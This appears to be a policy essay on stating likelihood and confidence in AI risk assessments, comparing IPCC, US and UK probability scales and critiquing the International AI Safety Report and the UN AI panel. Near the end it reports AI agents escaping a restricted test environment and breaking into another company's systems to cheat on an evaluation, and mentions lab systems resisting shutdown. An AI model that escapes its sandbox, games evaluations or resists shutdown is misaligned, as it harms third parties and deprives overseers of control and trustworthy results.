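Scenarios need no probabilities when officials use them only to look for weaknesses in a plan. Officials can usefully examine how a benefits system would cope with the Transformation Economy scenario whether its chance is 5% or 50%. Probabilities matter when they have to decide how much to spend on fixing those weaknesses. The Government Office for Science could keep its five scenarios free of numbers and publish probability ranges from several experts for the three levels of AI capability behind them, stating the assumption that Britain adds no new policy. It already makes some judgements of likelihood, such as its key finding that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030.

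## Stating likelihood and confidence in words and numbers

When the Government Office for Science calls greater AI autonomy "likely", the word means a chance of about 55% to 75% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. On the IPCC's scale it means at least 66%, and a reader who knows neither scale has to guess the probability.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the estimate. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a senior State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 80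 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

The board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely an attack was. A panel writing about AI can easily do the same, because optimists and pessimists can both accept a vague phrase.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. They also thought many readers would miss the intended meaning, and Kent admitted they had a point. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed the use of such terms and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about others. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976.

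### Three official scales

Governments and scientific panels now mostly use calibrated language, a fixed list of terms, each with a probability range. The IPCC's list comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The UK Government's "probability yardstick" appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

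| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (yardstick, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
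| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

The same probability can get different labels. A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, "unlikely" for an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" for a British one. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and the Delphi study's 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities falls in the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

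None of the scales is much use for small risks. LEAP's forecasts of an AI catastrophe include 0.08% and 5%. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance", although the second is over sixty times the first. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

British analysts use words to express likelihood so that readers don't think a judgement is more precise than it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range of probabilities, such as 90–95%, whenever authors know enough to give one. Printing a range beside each likelihood word meets both concerns.

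### Confidence and likelihood in the IPCC's system

The IPCC uses a second scale for confidence, which describes how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding. Confidence is not a probability. People can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". They then use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could choose different levels for the same combination.

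How much the authors then say depends on how much they know. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases.

| | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The process is poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
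| D | A range | Likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood, provided that confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution, on the same condition |

Authors can leave out the confidence level in cases E and F, since readers may assume that it is high. ICD 203 keeps the two scales apart in another way, by forbidding American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But the National Intelligence University found that American agencies use confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them. British analysts use a standard tool to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and the tool also takes account of how quickly the situation is changing. An AI panel could usefully copy that criterion.

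### One AI finding, step by step

Suppose a panel wants to report that rapid AI progress up to 2030 would increase the risk of catastrophe.

1. The panel defines the outcome as an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2050.
2. It separates the condition from the effect. How likely rapid progress is needs its own assessment, and this finding concerns only what rapid progress would lead to.
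3. It judges the evidence. No such catastrophe has happened, so the panel has only expert forecasts and theoretical arguments. The evidence is limited.
4. It judges the agreement. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, so agreement on the direction is fairly high. Agreement on the size of the risk is low, since sceptical and worried forecasters have given figures as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.
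5. It chooses a level. This is case B, because the panel has a view on the direction but not on the size. It assigns low confidence, since the experts who agree are all relying on judgement.
6. It stops there. A likelihood would require high confidence.

The finding would then read, "A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 would be more likely if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow (limited evidence, high agreement on direction, low confidence)."

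If the panel had instead tried to say how likely the catastrophe is, it would have had to report even less. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC reports only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

This is a serious drawback in reporting on AI, because readers learn the least about the gravest risks. The panel can reduce the problem by printing LEAP's median forecasts as survey results. It then vouches for what the experts answered, but not for the probabilities. It should also explain why its confidence is low, or readers may think it regards the finding as probably false. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they present them.

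### How readers interpret the terms

A scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated what probability the authors had meant and gave a lowest and a highest value. One group saw only the likelihood words. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

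The table helped little. Among people who could consult it, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that fitted the IPCC's definition, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Printing the range in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
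|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the sentence, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Double negatives may have made this worse. Three of the six sentences that used these terms contained one, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

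*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same pattern beyond a single American campus, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC does when given words alone, and 40% did when given numbers as well. Printing the range therefore clearly improved understanding, though most readers still misinterpreted the terms.

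Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. When Budescu and his co-workers derived new cut-off points from Americans' everyday understanding of the terms, correct interpretations in British and Australian samples rose from 26% to about 40%. He also recommended using categories that do not overlap and letting authors narrow a range when they know more, for instance to "likely (65–75%)". The 2009 experiment supports this, since people who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

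### Uncertainty and trust

Officials may worry that readers will stop trusting a report that admits how much is unknown. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment version, one group read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

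Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Only the caveat made a statistically significant difference. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat by 0.55. The effects on trust in the source were smaller, at 0.03 and 0.21.

van der Bles and colleagues then worked with the BBC on a live news article about the unemployment rate. Some readers saw only the rate, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no significant effect at all, so a writer who relies on it has probably not told readers about the uncertainty.

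These results are encouraging, but they concern present facts that someone could in principle measure, and forecasts may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, between 25% and 49% of participants in some earlier studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of the opposite. A government that publishes wide ranges about AI should expect to lose some trust, but it could lose more later if it publishes a falsely precise forecast and events prove it wrong.

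### How officials use uncertain evidence

Ministers and their advisers don't necessarily handle uncertainty better than the public, though they read more evidence. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 people, most of them at development-bank workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of results. They then saw new results, chosen at random to be better or worse than they had expected, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and gave a new estimate.

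Someone who follows the rules of probability should move part of the way towards a new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate),

k = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of new result).

Suppose an official expects AI tutoring to raise a test score by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 6. If the study's standard error is 1, then k, the weight given to the study's result, is 1/2, and the official should now expect a rise of 4 points. If the standard error is 3, k is 1/10 and the official should expect 2.4.

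Vivalt and Coville found that people adjusted too little for this difference and changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than their evidence justified, with a 95% range that was 31% too narrow. The three groups did not differ significantly in their biases. Policymakers, however, started with higher expectations and more certainty than researchers, even though they knew less about the programmes.

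People paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, and when they saw the range of the middle half of the results as well as the full interval. A report on AI can therefore describe a result as "a survey of 121 experts, half of whom answered between 2% and 4%" instead of giving only an interval.

National security officials are also too sure of their judgements. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of how likely statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. If they had been less certain of every judgement, 96% of them would have scored better.

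The officials answered quickly, and mostly about current facts, so the survey measured intuition rather than careful analysis. Even so, they were about as overconfident in words as in numbers, which undermines one argument for using words. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. Panel members could take a similar short test and see their scores before they agree on likelihoods.

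### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Authors also have to decide how much of the uncertainty to analyse. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out six levels of analysis in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996). The table applies them to AI-assisted cyberattacks on a country's hospitals, with invented figures for the damage in one year.

| Level | What the report gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | AI could help criminals to disable hospital computers. |
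| 1 | The worst case | Every hospital loses its systems for months. |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | £20 billion |
| 3 | A best estimate | £1 billion |
| 4 | One risk curve, with the chance of exceeding each level of damage | 50% for £1 billion, 10% for £5 billion, 1% for £20 billion |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, one for each theory or expert | For £20 billion, 0.1% on one theory and 1.9% on another |

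A higher level takes more work, so authors should choose the lowest level that is enough to make the decision. Level 0 is enough for a safeguard so cheap that any government would adopt it. Level 1 suits a hazard whose worst case a government can afford to prevent. It is less useful for AI in general, because somebody can always imagine human extinction, which makes the worst case the same under almost every policy.

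At level 2, one author's "plausible" may mean a chance of one in 20 and another's one in 1,000, so a minister can't compare their figures. A best estimate omits the extremes. The single curve at level 4 includes them but averages the competing theories, which hides their disagreement. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile if the chance of £20 billion in damage is above 1.5%. The single curve gives a chance of 1%, which counts against the safeguard, but the two separate curves show that the decision depends on which theory is right.

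Most published work on AI risk is far from that level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that public attempts at estimation mostly measure what AI models can do. Capabilities are a source of risk, but measuring them does not give the probability or size of the harm. For disputes like the one over loss of control, level 5 is usually the right aim, even if each "curve" is only two or three points from one school of thought.

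### Rare and extreme outcomes

An IPCC author can correctly describe both a 1% risk and a 30% risk as "unlikely". The difference may not matter for a delayed research project, but even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to report the extremes of a distribution as well as its centre, with numbers where possible. They also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences are severe.

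Kent thought this important enough for a special note to readers. When his office wrote that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American spy plane, it meant there was about a 25% chance that he would. Even when it wrote that it was "almost certain" he would not, there was still a chance of up to about 5% that he would.

For risks of a few per cent or less, the report should give the number and leave out the likelihood word if it adds nothing. Odds such as "1 in 1,000" are easier to picture than 0.1%, but it is safest to give both because the choice of format can change people's answers so much. Risks listed together should have the same denominator, because "5 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 200" and "1 in 50".

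The period matters as much as the format. A risk of 1 in 500 a year sounds negligible, but over 25 years it comes to

1 − (499/500)²⁵ = 4.9%.

A report should use the period that the decision covers, and add the yearly figure if the risk is fairly steady.

Comparing risks helps when the outcomes are similar, as in LEAP's estimate of AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Comparing the risk of a global catastrophe with the risk of being struck by lightning is much less useful, because lightning kills people one at a time. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both the probability that an outcome will happen and the probability that it won't, since people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving.

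### Writing "we do not know"

Some authors write "about as likely as not" or "50–50" when they have no idea how likely something is. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid this because "about as likely as not" means a probability between 33% and 66%. Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He did not allow "barely", "distinctly" or "seriously" before it, and warned that readers would stop noticing the word if a report used it for trivial matters.

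"There is no evidence that AI will do this" is riskier still, since it can mean that researchers looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a test detects half of all dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

If nobody has run the test, the chance is still 10%. The report should therefore say what researchers tested and how likely the test was to find a problem.

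A good statement of ignorance also explains why the answer is unknown and what, if anything, the evidence rules out. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* say that analysts should, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change how uncertain they are. Officials who know what to watch for are less likely to stop paying attention to the risk.

### One vague sentence, three better ones

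The sentence "There is a serious possibility that advanced AI could have catastrophic consequences" repeats the mistake of 1951 by using "serious possibility" without saying how likely that is. It also doesn't give a date or define "catastrophic". A better version depends on what the writers know and what the reader has to decide.

For a minister who has to compare AI with other dangers, the report can give numbers and say whose they are:

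> "In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% (1 in 100) if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% (5 in 100) if it is rapid."

A panel that has to put its own name to the finding, and can agree only on the direction, can state its confidence:

> "Rapid AI progress up to 2030 would make such a catastrophe more likely than slow progress would. We have low confidence in this finding because it relies on expert judgement and no comparable event has occurred. We cannot say how large the increase would be."

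If the panel can't agree even on that, it can still tell planners that the risk is open and what to watch for:

> "AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale by 2050. We do not know how likely this is, because experts rely on conflicting theories that nobody has been able to test. The lack of past cases does not show that the risk is small. We would revise this assessment if AI systems automated more than half of AI research."

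## Writing a report that scientists from many countries can agree on

Even a carefully worded finding needs the approval of whoever controls the text, so the same evidence can lead to quite different reports. The chair controls the text of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel's 40 members looked for wording that nearly all of them could accept, and the IPCC publishes its summaries only after government delegates have approved every line.

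### How the International AI Safety Report has presented the future

The interim edition of May 2024 stated that AI could lead to very positive outcomes, very negative ones or anything in between. Almost any expert could accept that statement, but it gave ministers no basis for planning because it described only the ends of the range.

The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the general statement and gave more detail on particular risks. For example, it reported that some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. It did not report how many experts held each view.

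Two shorter updates followed in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio et al., 2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used work by two other organisations to make the range more specific. They took four trajectories for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, called all of them plausible and gave none a probability. They also took forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute that have probabilities but concern narrow, measurable questions.

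One of the forecasts soon proved far too low. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. The United Nations panel, whose data run to May 2026, reports a best score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but AI had evidently passed the central estimate for 2030 within months of publication. Bengio and colleagues printed only the central estimates. If they had also printed the quartiles, readers could have seen whether some experts expected such a jump.

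The 2026 edition also contains a conditional forecast. The superforecasters put the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress at 8%, rising to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

Bengio and colleagues describe disagreement in ordinary prose, writing "experts disagree" even in headings, and they list gaps in the evidence. In the best passages, they explain why a dispute matters. For instance, after describing the argument over how fast organisations will adopt AI, they point out that policies designed for rapid adoption may be premature, while policies that assume slow adoption may be too weak. But in the chapter on future capabilities they don't say how many experts hold each view, so "some" could mean three people or half the profession. They also caution that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, according to *International AI Safety Report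 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The report also uses likelihood words without tying them to probabilities. Neither the introduction nor the chapter on future capabilities has a scale like the IPCC's, so readers have to guess how probable it is that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". "Plausible" is even vaguer, because the report applies it both to a complete stall and to a dramatic acceleration.

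A private poll would be an easy way to replace "some experts" with numbers, without requiring anyone to agree. Each writer and adviser could divide 100 points among the four trajectories according to how likely they think each one is, and the chair could publish the spread of answers. The poll would describe only the people who took part, but readers could see who was eligible because the report already lists the writers and advisers.

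### Who controls the text

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has ultimate responsibility for it and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, who have full discretion over its content. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to the expert advisory panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto.

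Governments take part through the advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated its members, who gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any contributor or even the chair. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is not on the list of nominating countries, but the writers did not need its consent to publish.

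This arrangement protects the writers from governments better than it protects them from other influences. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report, which covers their companies' products. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the writers' replies. If the AI report's writers did the same, readers could judge how much influence the companies had.

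In other respects the IPCC gives governments much more power. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. But government delegates meet with the authors to go through the short "summary for policymakers" line by line and approve it by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, but they can't stop the delegates from cutting a sentence.

A government can't easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates have approved, but delegates also remove text during the approval process. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped to lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, attended the approval meeting in Berlin in April 2014. By his account, delegates deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject because they would keep only what made no government uncomfortable. The full chapter remained intact, but busy officials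 are more likely to read the summary.

When the UN panel presented its first report, a journalist asked whether it could achieve much without making recommendations, since the IPCC's early descriptions of the science had had little effect. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Bengio replied that the truth gets distorted when people mix it with their preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. The UN therefore leaves policy to a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments negotiate.

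His answer is only half convincing, because the IPCC doesn't prescribe policy either, and that evidently doesn't keep politics out of its reports. It matters more that governments have no right to delete sentences from either of the AI reports.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN panel worked fast. Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the members had written the text in about a month and a half.

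The United Nations panel describes the result as "a broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa went further, calling the contents "the minimum we all agree on". An official who quotes a finding should rely on the panel's printed description, because some members may disagree with that finding.

The short schedule led to some small mistakes. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim covers only the United States. The panel also cites a large expert survey for an AI "contribution" to productivity of about 1.2% a year by 2030, but its footnote describes this figure as productivity growth in general, which would include growth from other sources. Neither mistake affects a main finding, and outside review would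 probably have caught both. The panel plans wider consultation with external experts for its later reports.

A more serious weakness is that the panel offers no alternative scenarios for AI progress. It describes a single sequence, with larger models and early AI agents in the short term, networks of agents and integrated robots in the medium term, and self-improving systems in the long term. It gives no dates or likelihoods for these stages. It mentions shortages of energy and data but doesn't describe a scenario in which progress stops.

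Yet at the launch Bengio stressed that many scenarios were plausible. He saw no evidence of a plateau, but thought companies could "hit a wall" as early as the next month, and he urged decision-makers to choose policies that would work in every scenario. The report itself does not include those scenarios.

The panel is more open about uncertainty in economics. It presents forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also says that it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, and its examples include jobs, the environment and the danger that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. The examples do not include the likelihood of losing control of AI, although that must have been one of the hardest questions the panel faced.

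| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | IPCC summary for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Government delegates, in a meeting with the authors |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Approve every line |
| Alternative futures | Four trajectories, without probabilities | None for AI progress | Several emissions scenarios, without probabilities |
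| Fixed scale for likelihood words | None in the introduction or the chapter on future capabilities | None | Yes |

### Whether agreement trims the extremes

Ressa told the press that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

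Whether she is right depends on what the members have to agree on. Consider again the five experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. All five could sign the statement "The chance is at least 0.1%". That is a floor in Ressa's sense, because four of them put the chance higher. If three signatures were enough, the statement could become "at least 5%", which is higher than two of the five estimates. A broad consensus lies somewhere between unanimity and a bare majority. But all five could also sign "Our estimates range from 0.1% to 60%", which includes both the lowest and the highest estimate.

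The need for agreement also makes it harder to include reassuring claims. A member who thinks AI progress is about to stop has to persuade colleagues too, and the panel's single sequence of increasingly capable systems suggests that this view may not have won enough support.

A scientific consensus can understate a danger, as the IPCC's did in 2007. The IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the models could not represent it, although scientists had already observed some glaciers speeding up. The IPCC disclosed the omission and warned that larger values were possible, but a coastal planner who looked only at the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres as the upper limit. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise the sea by several metres if it collapsed.

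Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors criticised this treatment in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that governments now accepted the basic science and needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. They wanted the IPCC to give observations and theory about as much weight as models, and to explore uncertainty more fully instead of concentrating on agreement.

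*Climate Change Prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and others, extended the criticism. It found that IPCC assessments had underestimated several effects of warming, and suggested that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and expects stronger evidence for alarming conclusions. If so, scientists tone down their findings before any government sees them, and a report controlled by its chair could have the same bias.

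One exception is a claim in another part of the same 2007 assessment that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This was a huge exaggeration, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. The error was in a long regional chapter, not in the summary that delegates had approved line by line. Intense scrutiny may remove false warnings as well as justified ones.

It's too early to tell how far the thesis applies to AI. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities, which fits the thesis, but they did so in anonymous surveys where nobody had to agree on a text. There are no outcomes to compare with the panels' judgements about catastrophic harm.

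The IPCC has since found a better way to report on the ice sheets. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea level rise by 2100, and added that a rise above that range, approaching two metres, "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high. It gave this statement low confidence because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Governments, which approve the text line by line, accepted the sentence. Even a report that requires strict consensus can therefore include an extreme outcome, as long as it separates what is possible from what is likely. An AI panel could write about loss of control in the same way.

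### The complaint that speculative dangers get too much room

Other critics believe that AI assessments err in the opposite direction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that policies designed to prevent a takeover by superintelligent machines could themselves do harm. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, raised a related point in a public discussion of the 2026 edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, she asked for attention to manipulation, loss of autonomy, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion, which together threaten democracy.

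The 2026 edition gave such critics a new reason to complain. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, although several of those harms are already happening.

The report defends the choice on the grounds that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel covers the wider effects. It calls the evidence robust for harm from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that the evidence for dangers from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. It also states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control.

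The table of contents only partly supports the critics. Loss of control has the longest of the eight sections on individual risks, but it takes up only about eight pages out of 51. Crime, unreliable systems and the labour market have about five pages each. Sceptics also contributed to the report. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was a member of the writing group. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its assumptions, was a senior adviser too. Still, readers may take the length of a section as a sign of how likely the danger is, so the writers should state that length does not indicate likelihood.

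The UN panel covers more of the harms that people already experience, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and poor performance in most of the world's languages. Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection to the report as a whole in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but approves of a line in which the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The panel's sequence of future stages does read as if the technology developed by itself. At the launch, Bengio said more explicitly that people develop AI under rules and incentives that they can change.

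Events have since made loss of control less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, as Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports. The agents had escaped their restricted environment to cheat on an evaluation. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel concludes that the incident combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

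This differs from the February report partly because the two reports define "loss of control" differently. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues used the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet that definition. The UN panel uses the term much more broadly, for any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio leads both groups, so officials could easily assume that the term means the same in both reports, and may then think that the scientists have reversed their view.

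### From a balanced summary to alarming headlines

The United Nations panel opens its summary by promising an analysis "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Before turning to the risks, it calls the potential benefits of AI enormous and gives examples such as earlier detection of breast cancer and a protein database that more than three million researchers use.

Little of that balance reached the headlines. The panel had written that "the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight remains open". The Next Web turned this encouraging sentence into a warning in its headline, *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026).

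Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, began its story by warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. The panel had written that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. These claims differ, because an agent can violate an instruction and still be easy to switch off. Rudaw's opening paragraph also mentions systems that resisted being shut down, but omits the panel's qualification that this happened in laboratories. The paraphrase does have some basis, though, because the panel also wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking.

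Some coverage was more balanced. *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*, in the French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express, led with both AI's considerable potential and the difficulty of regulating it. This shows that a journalist could write a balanced story from the same material, though a handful of articles is too few to judge how the world's press treated the report.

The people who launched the report share responsibility for the alarming headlines. Ressa offered reporters three, all of them warnings: the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. UN News (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General told governments "do not wait". The panel's web page, *Preliminary Report*, summarises the findings as a "central warning" that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Journalists who led with any of these statements were reporting the launch accurately.

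The same thing happened in September. The word "unraveling" in the Common Dreams headline came from the panel's press release, in which the panel announced that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Further down, the panel explained that it does not predict a severe loss of control, and does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The panel could have put this good statement of deep uncertainty in the first paragraph. Authors who want balanced coverage need to write a press release as balanced as their summary, and they could check it by asking a few outsiders to write a headline for it.

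### Slow reports and quick updates

Review and negotiation take time, during which AI keeps improving. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and released their report about two months later. If each edition has to last a year, its evidence will be 14 months old just before the next one appears. By then AI could complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

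2^(14/7) = 4 with the slower doubling, or 2^(14/4) = 11 with the faster one.

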